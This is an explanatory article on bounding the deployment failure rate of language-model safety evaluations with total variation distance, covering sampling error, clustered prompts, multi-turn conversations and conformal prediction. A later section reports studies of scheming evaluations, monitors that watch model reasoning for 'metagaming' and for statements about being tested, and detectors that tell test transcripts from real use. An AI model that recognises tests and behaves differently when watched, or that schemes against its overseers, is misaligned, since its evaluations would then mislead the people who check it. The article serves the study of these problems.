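# How far a safety evaluation's pass rate can be trusted when deployment traffic differs by a known total variation distance

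## What a pass rate measures and what changes at deployment

A safety evaluation tests how often a language model responds unsafely. Evaluators run the model on a set of prompts (the messages that users send to a model) and count the unsafe responses. The pass rate is the percentage of prompts that the model handles safely, and AI companies publish pass rates in the documents that accompany a new model. After release, the model receives different prompts because its users differ from the people or programs that wrote the test. A model with a 99.8% pass rate in testing may therefore have a higher or lower rate in use.

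How much a model's failure rate rises after release depends on how far the deployment prompts differ from the evaluation prompts. One measure of this difference is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Knowing this distance lets us put an upper limit on the rise. Whether that limit is ever low enough to justify a release is harder to determine and depends on what exactly a pass rate measures.

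### From prompts to a percentage

Evaluators draw prompts from a source such as a list written by experts, a public benchmark, the output of another model, or logs of earlier conversations. The model responds to each prompt, and a grader, which may be a person or another language model working from written rules, marks each response safe or unsafe. The pass rate is the fraction of responses marked safe.

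A safety evaluation draws its test prompts from a probability distribution Q, the evaluation distribution. The released model receives prompts from the deployment distribution P. The failure rate is the probability that the grader judges the response to a random prompt unsafe, and the pass rate is one minus the failure rate.

"Probability" covers the responses as well as the prompts. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a safe response one time and an unsafe one the next. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, ran each prompt in a test set 100 times at several temperatures (the temperature setting controls how random the word choice is). About 5.5% of responses failed at temperature 0 and about 7.6% at temperature 1. Safety benchmarks usually take a single response per prompt,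 often at temperature 0. Taking one response has little effect on an average over thousands of prompts, because the random differences mostly cancel out. The temperature matters more, because a test at 0 measures a somewhat different failure rate from the one users encounter at 1.

The model fails on prompt x with probability h(x). Its failure rate in testing, R(Q), is the average of h(x) over prompts drawn from Q, and its failure rate in deployment, R(P), is the average over prompts drawn from P. Both averages use the same h, so any gap between them comes from differences in how likely Q and P make each prompt. This no longer holds if there is a behaviour change, meaning that the model responds differently to the same prompt in testing and in deployment.

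Before release, a company would like to have a certificate, which is an upper limit on the deployment failure rate that holds with stated confidence under stated assumptions. The certificate limits the average failure rate but not the severity of individual failures. At ten million prompts a day, a failure rate of 0.3% means 30,000 unsafe responses a day, and the worst of them could be arbitrarily bad. A small group of users could also fare far worse than the rest, as long as the overall average stays within the limit.

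### An example release

The figures in this example are invented. A company tests a model on 20,000 prompts from four user populations, each a group of users with its own distribution of prompts. Together the four populations make up a prompt mixture. Each population's share is the fraction of prompts it contributes, written q for the evaluation and p for deployment. Low-resource languages have little written text for a model to learn from.

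| User population | Share in evaluation (q) | Test prompts | Failures | Failure rate | Share in deployment (p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General English chat | 0.60 | 12,000 | 12 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| Developers | 0.25 | 5,000 | 5 | 0.1% | 0.25 |
| Speakers of low-resource languages | 0.05 | 1,000 | 20 | 2.0% | 0.15 |
| People in distress | 0.10 | 2,000 | 10 | 0.5% | 0.10 |
| All | 1.00 | 20,000 | 47 | 0.235% | 1.00 |

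The model fails 47 times in 20,000, a failure rate of 0.235% and a pass rate of 99.765%. Now suppose that the four failure rates in the table are exactly right and still hold after release. Weighting them by the deployment shares gives

0.50 × 0.1% + 0.25 × 0.1% + 0.15 × 2.0% + 0.10 × 0.5% = 0.425%.

The failure rate in deployment is 1.8 times the rate in the test, even though the model has not changed. Nearly all of the increase comes from speakers of low-resource languages. Their share of prompts is three times what it was in the test, and the model fails them twenty times as often as it fails English chat users.

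A measured failure rate can differ from the deployment failure rate for two reasons. The first is sampling error, since the 20,000 prompts are a finite sample from Q. The second is the difference between P and Q, which would remain even if the company knew R(Q) exactly.

### Sampling error

Statisticians have had an exact treatment of sampling error since 1934, the Clopper-Pearson interval. It rests on the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each number of failures in n independent trials. For a one-sided 95% limit, look for the failure rate at which a result as good as the observed one would turn up only 5% of the time. In the example release that means solving

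Probability of 47 or fewer failures in 20,000 trials at rate r = 0.05,

and the answer is r ≈ 0.30%. A model with that failure rate would fail about 60 times in such a test on average, and it would get away with 47 or fewer about one time in twenty. So the company can claim, with 95% confidence, that R(Q) is below about 0.30%. The deployment failure rate in the example is 0.425%, well outside that limit. Nobody has made a statistical mistake here; the interval is about Q, and users send prompts from P.

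If a test of n independent prompts finds no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. A model with failure rate r passes all n prompts with probability (1 − r)^n, and setting this equal to 0.05 gives r ≈ 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 20,000 prompts with no failures, the bound is about 0.015%.

Public benchmarks are much smaller than that. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the arithmetic to AdvBench, a widely cited benchmark of 520 adversarial prompts. Zero failures in 520 gives a 95% upper limit on the failure rate of 0.57%, or roughly one in 174. A model that fails on one prompt in 1,000 has a 59% chance of recording zero failures on such a test. That result is 0.77 times as likely from this model as from one that fails half as often, so it barely helps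 to tell the two apart.

If a category of harm occurs once in 100 prompts, an evaluation needs 299 independent prompts to bring the chance of missing it entirely below 5%. It needs about 3,000 if the harm occurs once in 1,000 prompts, and about 30,000 if it occurs once in 10,000. The largest of the eight suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts. A few hundred independent prompts are still enough for a harm that occurs once in 100, so these figures don't show that benchmarks are worthless, and Kaur doesn't conclude that they are.

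Comparing models takes more prompts. To detect a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power (an 80% chance of noticing the drop if it is real), an evaluator needs about 3,700 prompts for each model. A test that is large enough to put a limit on one model's failure rate can therefore be far too small to show that this model is safer than the last.

All of these numbers require independent prompts, which real test sets rarely have. Evaluators tend to write a few hundred templates and generate variants of each, and a model that fails on one variant is more likely than usual to fail on the others. If the 20 failures among speakers of low-resource languages in the example release were all paraphrases of one request, the company would have counted one weakness 20 times. Finding that weakness at all would have depended on whether that one request was in the test set.

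The standard correction is the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a cluster and ρ is the correlation between failures within a cluster. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With 25 variants per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so the example's 20,000 prompts provide about as much information as 5,900 independent ones. This raises the 95% limit from 0.30% to roughly 0.37%. The new limit is approximate because using a reduced count in a binomial formula is itself an approximation. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, which includes the correlation directly.

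One multi-turn test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 used clustered conversations, with ten generated from each of sixteen scenarios about covert influence campaigns. If results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.1, the 160 conversations estimate the pass rate about as precisely as 84 independent ones would. At a correlation of 0.5, they are equivalent to about 29.

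A pass rate also depends on what the evaluator counts as a trial. By Kaur's count, an expert attacker who sends a hundred probes, adjusting each one in light of the last, has run one trial and should not report a hundred. Kaur also cites the 2023 model card for Claude 2, for which Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported a response worse than a standard refusal for four prompts. That is 1.2% of prompts, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive individual responses, and the published numbers don't show how many of the five responses to each of those four prompts were bad. The rate per response could therefore be anywhere from about 0.2%, if one was bad each time, to 1.2%, if all five were.

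### Why more test prompts cannot close the gap

Engineers who certify safety-critical software met this problem long before language models existed. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a system that handles 4,602 test demands without failing. An assessor may then claim, with 99% confidence, that the system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. This claim assumes that the grader reports a failure if and only if there is one, and that the tests pick each case with the same probability as real operation does.

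The condition on the grader matters a lot when failures are rare. If a grader wrongly flags one safe response in 1,000, it adds about 20 false failures to a test of 20,000 prompts, which would be nearly half of the 47 failures in the example release.

The condition on the test cases requires Q to equal P. Engineers can come close to meeting it for some systems. Bishop and colleagues describe the software that helps shut down Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor. After regulators licensed the plant, the software was tested extensively on statistically representative cases, and the results supported a failure probability of one in 1,000 with high confidence. Engineers can model the limited range of demands on a reactor protection system. A general-purpose chatbot's inputs are harder to model because they depend on what its users choose to type, and the users change over time.

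A larger test does not correct for a mismatch between P and Q. Suppose a model fails on every prompt written in one unusual encoding and on no others. Under Q, such prompts make up one in 100,000. A test of 20,000 prompts contains none of them 82% of the time, so the model most likely gets a perfect score. If the encoding then becomes more popular and these prompts make up 5% of deployment traffic, the deployment failure rate is 5%. A test of a million prompts would have found about ten failures and correctly estimated R(Q) at 0.001%, but the deployment failure rate is 5,000 times higher.

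Kaur puts the point in its most general form. The region can be as rare as one likes under Q and cover almost all of P, so without some assumption that links the two distributions, a clean test places no upper limit whatever on the deployment failure rate. (An evaluator who read those ten failures would of course notice the encoding, and could go and test it. The information is in the transcripts, but the pass rate averages it away.)

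The example release shows a milder version of this. If the company tests ten times as many prompts in the same mixture and the failure rates hold, its 95% limit falls from about 0.30% to 0.25%. With a hundred times as many, it falls to 0.24%. The deployment failure rate stays at 0.425%. More testing tightens the limit only on the failure rate for the test mixture, and arguably leaves the company worse off because the number now looks more trustworthy.

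Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. The average textual similarity score was about 0.18 between benchmark prompts and about 0.06 between benchmark prompts and real queries. This is good evidence that the benchmarks do not represent ordinary use, though their designers never meant them to. The benchmarks may still resemble prompts from deliberate attackers, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of those. No one can convert these similarity scores into a total variation distance.

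### How laboratories report pass rates

Unlike the example release, the system cards that AI companies publish with their models mostly report failure rates on prompts chosen for difficulty. The main single-turn test in Anthropic's September 2026 card used requests that were harmful or clearly broke the company's usage policy, across 16 policy areas and in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. It included no requests in other languages, such as Khmer or Yoruba. Claude Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response 94.67% of the time (± 0.73%) without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places ahead of the user's message. With the near-final system prompt for the claude.ai website, the rate was 99.53% (± 0.08%).

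The failure rate is 5.33% without the instructions and 0.47% with them, an elevenfold difference on the same evaluation. The gap comes from h, since the instructions change how the model responds. Developers who build on the bare model get something closer to the higher failure rate, so a certificate for one version would not apply to the other. The pass rate also depends on the grader. Anthropic describes its grading as deliberately conservative, and the grader flagged many responses that discouraged drug use but gave procedural detail.

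The results table doesn't give the number of prompts. If the two margins were 95% intervals on independent prompts, they would imply samples of about 3,600 and 28,000, so a reader can't work out the sample size from them or tell how much clustering has widened them. Some scores of 100% have no margin, including the one for Claude Fable 5.1 on claude.ai for single-turn requests that pose a risk of suicide or self-harm. The rule of three would give an upper limit on the failure rate for these scores. For example, a perfect score on 500 independent prompts is compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.6%.

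OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also from September, is more explicit about where its prompts come from. The company built its main safety benchmark from difficult production conversations, focusing on cases its existing models did not yet handle well, and it warns that "error rates are not representative of average production traffic." In a separate test of jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's refusals), attacker models wrote the prompts under instructions to break earlier GPT models. GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3% of the high-risk biology prompts, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 5.8%. Because OpenAI chose prompts that would defeat models of GPT-5.6 Sol's generation, the 5.8% figure does not imply that GPT-5.6 Sol gave dangerous help to nineteen in twenty users who asked about biology.

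Difficult prompts are a sensible choice for finding weaknesses and comparing models, because every recent model would score close to 100% on an easy test. They also tend to make a model look worse than it will be on average, which is the safer direction to err, but this is not guaranteed. Suppose that one deployment prompt in 1,000 is a harmful request of the kind that Anthropic tests. At a failure rate of 5.33%, those requests add about 0.005 percentage points to the deployment failure rate. The rest comes from the other 999 prompts, including ambiguous prompts, very long prompts and prompts in untested languages, and the score on harmful requests puts no limit on how often the model fails on them.

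Kaur also found gaps in basic reporting. Nine public documents from AI companies, issued between 2023 and May 2025, contained only one result reported with the exact numbers of both failures and trials, and none with a description of how the trials depended on one another. OpenAI has since given both counts for at least one measure, a forecast from its own coding traffic in which the smaller model GPT-6 Sol drew 42 serious flags in 50,319 tasks. Anyone can compute a limit on R(Q) from two such counts, but a limit on R(P) also requires a measure of how much the deployment traffic differs from the test prompts.

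## Total variation distance and the bound it gives

Total variation distance expresses the difference between test prompts and deployment prompts as a single number from 0 to 1. It is 0 when P and Q are the same distribution, and 1 when no prompt can come from both. A company that knows this number and the failure rate in testing can calculate the highest possible failure rate in deployment. The calculation takes one line, but for rare failures the result is usually too high to be useful.

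### Three definitions of the same number

Total variation distance has several equivalent definitions, and *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) gives the three that matter here. To illustrate all three, suppose users can send only three prompts: a request for a recipe, a question about code, and a question about the dose of a medicine.

| Prompt | Probability in evaluation (Q) | Probability in deployment (P) | Difference (P − Q) |
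|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Code | 0.3 | 0.4 | +0.1 |
| Dose | 0.2 | 0.3 | +0.1 |

**Largest gap over events.** An event is any set of prompts, so the distance is

δ = max over all sets A of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

Three prompts form eight sets, counting the empty one. The set containing only the recipe has probability 0.5 in one distribution and 0.3 in the other, a gap of 0.2. The set {code, dose} also has a gap of 0.2, and no other set has a gap above 0.1, so δ, the largest gap, is 0.2. Even with millions of possible prompts, finding δ doesn't require checking every set, because the prompts more likely under P than under Q always form a set with the largest gap.

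**Half the summed difference.** Add up the absolute differences prompt by prompt and halve the total:

δ = ½ × (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.2.

The half is there because probability that leaves one prompt has to turn up at another, so the full sum counts every move twice.

The distance δ is the lowest probability that a test prompt and a deployment prompt differ when they are drawn as a pair. Each prompt must follow its own distribution, but the two draws may depend on each other in any way. Statisticians call such a pairing a coupling. In the example, P and Q overlap by 0.3 on recipes, 0.3 on code and 0.2 on doses, for a total of 0.8. One coupling that reaches the minimum uses the same prompt for both draws with probability 0.8, chosen in those proportions. The rest of the time, the test prompt is the recipe and the deployment prompt is code or dose with equal probability. The test prompt is then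 a recipe with probability 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, as P requires, and the other probabilities also match P and Q. The two prompts differ exactly 20% of the time, which equals δ.

Two independent draws would differ 67% of the time, so the draws have to be paired deliberately. Levin makes the same comparison in *Coupling* with two coins, one that lands heads with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.6. If the coins are tossed separately, they disagree half the time. If one random number between 0 and 1 decides both tosses, they disagree 10% of the time, which is the total variation distance between the coins.

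Under the coupling definition, δ = 0.2 means that someone could turn the test traffic into the deployment traffic by replacing one prompt in five.

Some authors leave out the factor of one half, so their distances run from 0 to 2. Gibbs and Su warn about this, and the lecture slides in University of Pennsylvania's *Distribution Shift* (2024) are an example. A reader who mistakes a doubled distance for an ordinary one gets a limit on the failure rate that is true but looser than necessary. Halving a distance that has already been halved is worse, because the resulting limit can be false. The convention is sometimes hard to spot. Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, state that the distance is at least as large as the gap between the two averages of any function with values from −1 to 1. That is correct in general only for the doubled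 distance. The function they use has values from 0 to 1, so their conclusion holds under either convention.

### From the distance to a limit on the failure rate

If the failure rate in testing, R(Q), is ε and the total variation distance between P and Q is δ, then the failure rate in deployment is at most ε + δ. The proof has four steps.

1. Both failure rates average the same function h(x), the probability that the model fails on prompt x. Their difference R(P) − R(Q) is therefore the sum, over all prompts, of h(x) × [P(x) − Q(x)].
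2. Split the prompts into the set A of those that are more likely under P, and the rest.
3. Outside A, the bracket is zero or negative and h(x) is never negative, so these prompts cannot raise the sum. Drop them.
4. Inside A, the bracket is positive and h(x) is at most 1, so replacing h(x) by 1 can only raise the sum. What remains is P(A) − Q(A), which is δ.

So R(P) ≤ ε + δ, and swapping P and Q in the argument gives R(P) ≥ ε − δ. The pass rate therefore also changes by at most δ.

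This is the simplest transfer bound, and it is older than language models. Feng and Tian (2024), in *Generic Analysis of Domain Adaptation by Divergence Notions*, prove a version of it line by line and credit it to papers by Ben-David and colleagues from 2006 and 2010, which studied classifiers trained on one population and used on another. The version in Feng and Tian's slides adds a term for cases where the correct answer to the same input differs between the two populations. A safety evaluation needs a similar term if the model responds differently to the same prompts in deployment. If its probability of failing on a test prompt differs in deployment by β on average, the bound becomes ε + β + δ. The plain bound assumes that β is zero, and measuring the prompts cannot verify that assumption.

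A similar bound holds when a grader scores severity instead of marking each response safe or unsafe. *On the Random Sampling of Pairs, with Pedestrian examples* (2012) notes that δ is also the largest difference between a function's averages under the two distributions, over all functions with values from 0 to 1. Average severity on a scale from 0 to 1 therefore changes by at most δ between evaluation and deployment, and on a scale from 0 to 10 by at most 10δ.

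### Why the limit cannot be lower

In the toy example, a model that fails on every question about code or doses and never on recipes reaches the limit. Its failure rate rises by the full 0.2, from 50% in testing to 70% in deployment. The failure rate of a model that fails only on doses rises from 20% to 30%, and that of a model that fails only on recipes falls from 50% to 30%. The prompts and the distance are the same in all three cases, but the models fail on different topics.

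A worst case also exists for other values of ε and δ, as long as ε + δ is at most 1. Moving probability δ from prompts that the model passes to prompts that it fails turns Q into a new distribution at distance δ from Q, with a failure rate of exactly ε + δ. (If the model never fails under Q, the failing prompts must be ones that the test could not have contained.) Any upper limit below ε + δ that is based only on ε and δ will therefore be wrong for some deployment that fits the same two numbers. Proving a lower limit requires more information, such as which prompts moved or how the model does on them.

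An exact formula makes the point clearer. Let a be the failure rate on the prompts that arrive, meaning the extra traffic that P has and Q lacks, and let b be the failure rate on the prompts that leave. Then

R(P) = R(Q) + δ × (a − b).

The bound sets a = 1 and b = 0, which assumes that the model fails every new prompt and passed every prompt that no longer appears.

This worst case is too pessimistic for an ordinary change in the customer base, but it is what happened with the unusual encoding from the previous section, on which the model always failed. When the encoding spread to 5% of traffic, δ was 0.04999 and the failure rate rose by the same amount. Traffic could plausibly change this way, because people who want unsafe responses look for prompts that produce them and share what they find, which moves some of the traffic towards the model's failures. A company that sets *a* well below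 1 is assuming that such prompts will stay a small part of the new traffic.

### The example release

In the example release, general English chat loses a share of 0.10 and speakers of low-resource languages gain it, while the other two shares stay put. Half the summed difference is

δ = ½ × (0.10 + 0 + 0.10 + 0) = 0.10.

This is the distance between the prompts themselves if each population keeps sending the same kinds of prompts as in the test and no two populations send the same prompt. If populations share some prompts, the distance can only be smaller.

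The measured failure rate is 0.235%, so the upper bound on the deployment failure rate is 10.235%. The true deployment rate is 0.425%, so the bound is about 24 times the true rate. At ten million prompts a day, the company could promise only that unsafe responses would not exceed about a million a day, when the actual number would be 42,500.

The bound is loose because it replaces a − b in the exact formula with 1. Here the arriving prompts are in low-resource languages, where the model fails 2.0% of the time, and the departing prompts are English chat, where it fails 0.1% of the time. So a − b is 0.019, and the failure rate rises by 0.10 × 0.019, or 0.19 percentage points. The company knows the four shares and the four failure rates, so it could calculate a much tighter estimate than the bound, but someone who has only the overall pass rate and δ could not.

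A complete certificate must also allow for sampling error. Adding δ to the 95% upper limit on R(Q), about 0.30%, gives 10.3%. The deployment failure rate is then at most 10.3%, with 95% confidence, provided that the test prompts are independent draws from Q, the distance between P and Q is at most 0.10, the model responds to each prompt as it did in the test, and the grader makes no mistakes. If the company only has an estimate of δ, the 5% chance of error must also cover the uncertainty in that estimate.

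Almost all of the 10.3% is δ. If the model had passed all 20,000 prompts, its certificate would still be 10.0%. Unlimited testing would lower the original certificate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. To certify a failure rate of 0.5% with its existing test, the company would have to show that δ is at most about 0.002, so that deployment traffic differs from the test mixture by no more than about one prompt in 500.

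### Common failures and rare failures

The bound adds the same δ whatever the failure rate. An extra two percentage points make little difference when a model fails 20% of the time, but they are 200 times a failure rate of one in 10,000. In the table, the rows with a failure rate of 0.235% use the example release, and the others are invented. All of them leave out sampling error.

| Failure rate in testing (ε) | Distance (δ) | Limit in deployment (ε + δ) | Tolerated failure rate | Does the limit meet it? | Largest δ that would |
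|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.02 | 22% | 25% | Yes | 0.05 |
| 5% | 0.02 | 7% | 10% | Yes | 0.05 |
| 1% | 0.02 | 3% | 2% | No | 0.01 |
| 0.235% | 0.10 | 10.235% | 0.5% | No | 0.00265 |
| 0.235% | 0.002 | 0.435% | 0.5% | Yes | 0.00265 |
| 0.01% | 0.002 | 0.21% | 0.02% | No | 0.0001 |
| 0% | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.01% | No | 0.0001 |

In the last row, the model has no failures in testing and still fails to qualify, because the limit can never be lower than δ. For any model to qualify, δ must be smaller than the failure rate the company will tolerate. If the company would accept a harm once in 100,000 prompts, δ must be below 0.00001. Measures of difference that multiply the failure rate, instead of adding to it, do not have this problem.

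The 20% row could describe over-refusal, where a model fails by refusing a harmless request, because the proof works for any property of a response. Suppose a company sends its model 2,000 harmless requests on sensitive subjects and the model refuses 400. The 95% upper limit on the refusal rate for the test mixture is about 21.5%. If the real requests of this kind lie within δ = 0.02 of the test mixture, the company can certify that the model will refuse at most 23.5% of them, without knowing how the requests will change.

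The bound can also rank two models when failures are common. If a second model refuses 30% of the same requests, it will refuse at least 28% in deployment, while the first model will refuse at most 22% (ignoring sampling error). The order is guaranteed to be the same in deployment whenever the gap in testing is more than 2δ. For two models that fail on 0.1% and 0.2% of prompts, this requires δ to be below 0.0005.

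The lower limit, ε − δ, can justify holding a release back. If a company tolerates a 5% failure rate and measures 20%, then even at δ = 0.10 the model will fail at least 10% of the time in deployment, so the company can't dismiss the result by arguing that the test prompts were unrepresentative. The additive bound is therefore more useful for rejecting bad models than for approving good ones.

### Conversations

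So far a prompt has meant one message. Many failures build up over a conversation, though, and for those P and Q have to be distributions over whole conversations. Small differences between P and Q at each turn accumulate.

Suppose that at every turn, whatever has passed so far, the next user message in deployment has a distribution within δ of the one in testing. Over T turns, the distance between whole conversations is then at most

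1 − (1 − δ)^T.

The proof uses the coupling definition. Suppose we build a test conversation and a deployment conversation side by side. As long as they are identical so far, the next two user messages come from distributions within δ of each other, so a coupling can make them match with probability at least 1 − δ. When they match, the model sees the same history in both conversations, so its replies can be made to match too. All T turns therefore match with probability at least (1 − δ)^T, and the distance between the conversations is at most 1 − (1 − δ)^T. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) proves the two-step case for independent draws, where the bound is 2δ − δ².

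With δ = 0.02, the distance can reach 0.18 after ten turns and 0.64 after fifty. If a model fails in 1% of fifty-turn test conversations, the upper bound on its failure rate in deployment is about 65%. To keep the distance between fifty-turn conversations to 0.02, the company would need a δ of about 0.0004 at each turn.

Real traffic could reach the distance of 0.64. Suppose that at each turn, with probability 0.02, deployment users send a kind of message that never occurs in the test, and that they otherwise behave like the test users. After fifty turns, 64% of deployment conversations contain at least one such message and no test conversation does. The distance grows much more slowly if users only change the proportions of messages that already occur in the test. For instance, if each turn is one of two messages and a 50:50 split becomes 52:48, the distance after fifty independent turns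 is about 0.11.

The condition "whatever has passed so far" is strict. A company might pool all the user messages from its test conversations, compare them with all the messages from deployment, and find no difference. The conversations could still be completely different, because the same messages can come in a different order, and the order matters when a user leads up to a harmful request in small steps. If a test contains only single-turn prompts and 60% of deployment conversations go beyond one turn, δ is at least 0.6, whatever the messages contain.

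### The same inequality in conformal prediction

Statisticians have tested this bound in conformal prediction, a method that adds a margin of error to the output of any predictive model. The user picks a coverage level, say 90%, and measures the model's errors on calibration data. The method then gives a range around each new prediction, wide enough that the true value falls inside it at least 90% of the time. This guarantee holds if the new data come from the same distribution as the calibration data, but coverage can drop if they don't. Barber and colleagues found a long stretch of Australian electricity-use data in which the ranges contained the true value far less often than the intended 90%.

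The same proof applies to prediction ranges if we count ranges that miss the true value instead of unsafe responses. Correia and Louizos show in a few lines that coverage, the share of ranges that contain the true value, falls by at most δ. With a target of 90% and δ = 0.05, coverage is at least 85%, which many users could accept. With the same δ and a target of 99.9%, the share of misses could rise from 0.1% to 5.1%. Barber and colleagues note that their own additive bound can also allow a substantial increase in errors when the tolerated error rate is extremely low.

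They also keep the loss small when data drift gradually by giving older data less weight. If the distribution moves by at most 0.0001 per time step and each step back in time reduces a data point's weight by 1%, coverage falls by at most 0.02. An evaluator who draws test prompts from past traffic could do something similar, but the weighting reduces the effective sample size. At that rate, even an unlimited history is equivalent to only about 200 equally weighted prompts, which is enough to study over-refusal but far too few to study a failure that occurs once in 1,000 prompts.

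A sharper form of the result uses the distance between the model's errors on the two sets of data instead of the distance between the data themselves. Barber and colleagues consider this distinction important because data can change a lot without affecting the errors. For a safety evaluation, the equivalent is the distance between the distributions of pass/fail grades. In the example release that distance is 0.0019, while the distance between the prompts is 0.10. But the distance between the grades equals the size of the change in the failure rate, so a company would have to grade deployment responses to find it and would then no longer need a bound.

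Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025) object in *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* that total variation distance ignores where two distributions differ. Coverage depends on how many errors exceed a threshold, so a change in the errors far from that threshold may not affect coverage. They therefore use a different distance. The objection applies at least as strongly to safety evaluations. If a tenth of all prompts changed from English recipes to French recipes, δ would be 0.10, the same as if they had changed to requests for nerve agents.

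Dewolf (2024), in *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification*, checked the bound by simulation. Dewolf pooled calibration data from three normal distributions, measured coverage for one of them, and repeated this with the three progressively further apart. Dewolf found the bound "too weak in general." It soon guaranteed practically nothing, while actual coverage levelled off at about 55%. The distributions were artificial and some were very far apart, and the bound is tighter when the shift is mild. But Dewolf could explain the 55% floor without using any distance, from the coverage target and each distribution's share of the pooled data.

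## Whether the distance can be known

A certificate of ε + δ is valid only if the true distance is no larger than the number the company enters for δ, so the company needs an upper limit on the distance. Most measurements give a lower limit, because total variation distance is the largest gap, over all sets of prompts, between a set's probability in the evaluation and its probability in deployment. Finding one set with a gap of 0.3 proves that the distance is at least 0.3. To prove that it is at most 0.3, the company would have to rule out a larger gap for every other set, including sets nobody has thought of.

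### What a classifier proves

A classifier that tries to tell test prompts from real ones picks out a set of prompts, namely those it flags as coming from a test. The gap for that set is the difference between two measurable rates, so

δ ≥ (fraction of test prompts flagged) − (fraction of deployment prompts flagged).

This holds however the classifier works and however bad it is. If it flags 60% of both groups, the inequality gives δ ≥ 0, which is true of any two distributions. Michel and Näf (2020), in *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance*, subtract a margin for sampling error. For large samples and 95% confidence the margin is

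1.645 × √(a(1 − a)/m + b(1 − b)/n),

where a and b are the two measured rates and m and n are the numbers of test and deployment prompts. The classifier must have learned from other data.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (June 2026), used separate calls to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to classify the model's own transcripts as evaluations or ordinary use. About 10,000 transcripts came from scheming-propensity evaluations, which test whether a model will deceive or sabotage the people it works for, and 300,000 were real ChatGPT conversations. GPT-5.2 labelled 99.99% of the scheming tests as evaluations, against 5.38% of the ChatGPT conversations. The difference between these rates shows that the distance is at least 0.946, with a margin for sampling error below 0.001.

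With δ that large, the additive bound is almost uninformative. Even if GPT-5.2 had passed every scheming test, it could still fail in 94.6% of real conversations without violating the bound. The bound is little better for the other evaluations in the study, which included a mathematics competition and several sets of coding tasks. The detector recognised at least 98.9% of the transcripts in each group, so δ is at least 0.935 for all of them. Designers of scheming tests want situations that rarely occur in ordinary use, so a large δ is not a defect in the test. But the company can't use this bound to carry the result over to deployment.

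Williams and colleagues also ran two monitors on the model's written reasoning. One looked for statements that the model was being tested, and the other for "metagaming", meaning reasoning about how the model is being overseen. Each monitor gives a separate lower limit on the same distance.

| What the detector or monitor looks for | Scheming tests | Production | Lower limit on δ | Simulated deployment | Lower limit on δ |
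|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any sign of an evaluation | 99.99% | 5.38% | 0.946 | 5.12% | 0.0026 |
| Metagaming | 61.87% | 0.12% | 0.618 | 0.076% | 0.0004 |
| Statements about being tested | 26.80% | 0.018% | 0.268 | 0.007% | 0.0001 |

All three limits for the scheming tests are correct, and the highest is the most informative. Someone who saw only the last row might have guessed that δ was about 0.27.

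For the simulated deployments, Williams and colleagues took real conversations up to one of the user's messages and had the model write a new reply to that message. The detector flagged 5.12% of these replies, a slightly lower rate than in real production. The difference in rates shows that the distance is at least about 0.003, or 0.0016 after allowing for sampling error. It sets no upper limit, so the true distance could still be 0.3.

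### Transcripts and prompts

The detector read whole transcripts, while the additive bound uses the distance between prompts. The two distances are equal if the same model wrote the responses under the same set-up. The probability of a transcript is the probability of the prompt multiplied by k(y|x), the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x. If k is the same in testing and deployment, then

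distance between transcripts = ½ × Σ over x of |P(x) − Q(x)| × Σ over y of k(y|x),

and the last sum is 1 for every prompt, which leaves the distance between prompts. "Prompt" here has to cover everything the model received, including the system prompt and the output of any tools. If the model or the set-up differs, the transcripts can be further apart than the prompts. They can never be closer, because each transcript contains its prompt.

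GPT-5.2 wrote the responses in both the scheming tests and the production conversations. Williams and colleagues also read some of the detector's reasoning across the evaluations and found that it relied mostly on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Those cues are in the prompts, so 0.946 is a fair lower limit for the prompts too. In the simulated deployments, by contrast, the prompts came from real traffic, and the small gap in the detector's rates may well come from the researchers' use of a different system to generate responses from the one that serves users.

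The measured distance can depend on which models wrote the transcripts. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected real deployment conversations from six models and asked all six to judge whether each conversation was an evaluation. On a scale from 0 to 1, conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.155 lower on average than the rest. Two groups' average scores on such a scale can differ by at most δ, so these groups are at least about 0.155 apart, even though all the conversations came from real use. Users of different models also ask for different things, but Li and colleagues found that the models' style was the main cause of the gap. An evaluator who compares test transcripts from one model with chat logs from another may therefore be measuring the difference between the models.

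A company could also use the transcript distance directly in the bound. The grader marks transcripts, so the failure rate changes by at most the distance between the evaluation and deployment transcripts, even if the model's behaviour also changes. But a new model has no deployment transcripts until the company releases it.

### Lower limits from an AUC score

Many studies of detectors report the area under the curve (AUC, also written AUROC) instead of the two rates. If a detector gives every transcript a score, the AUC is the probability that a random test transcript scores higher than a random deployment transcript, with ties counting half. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

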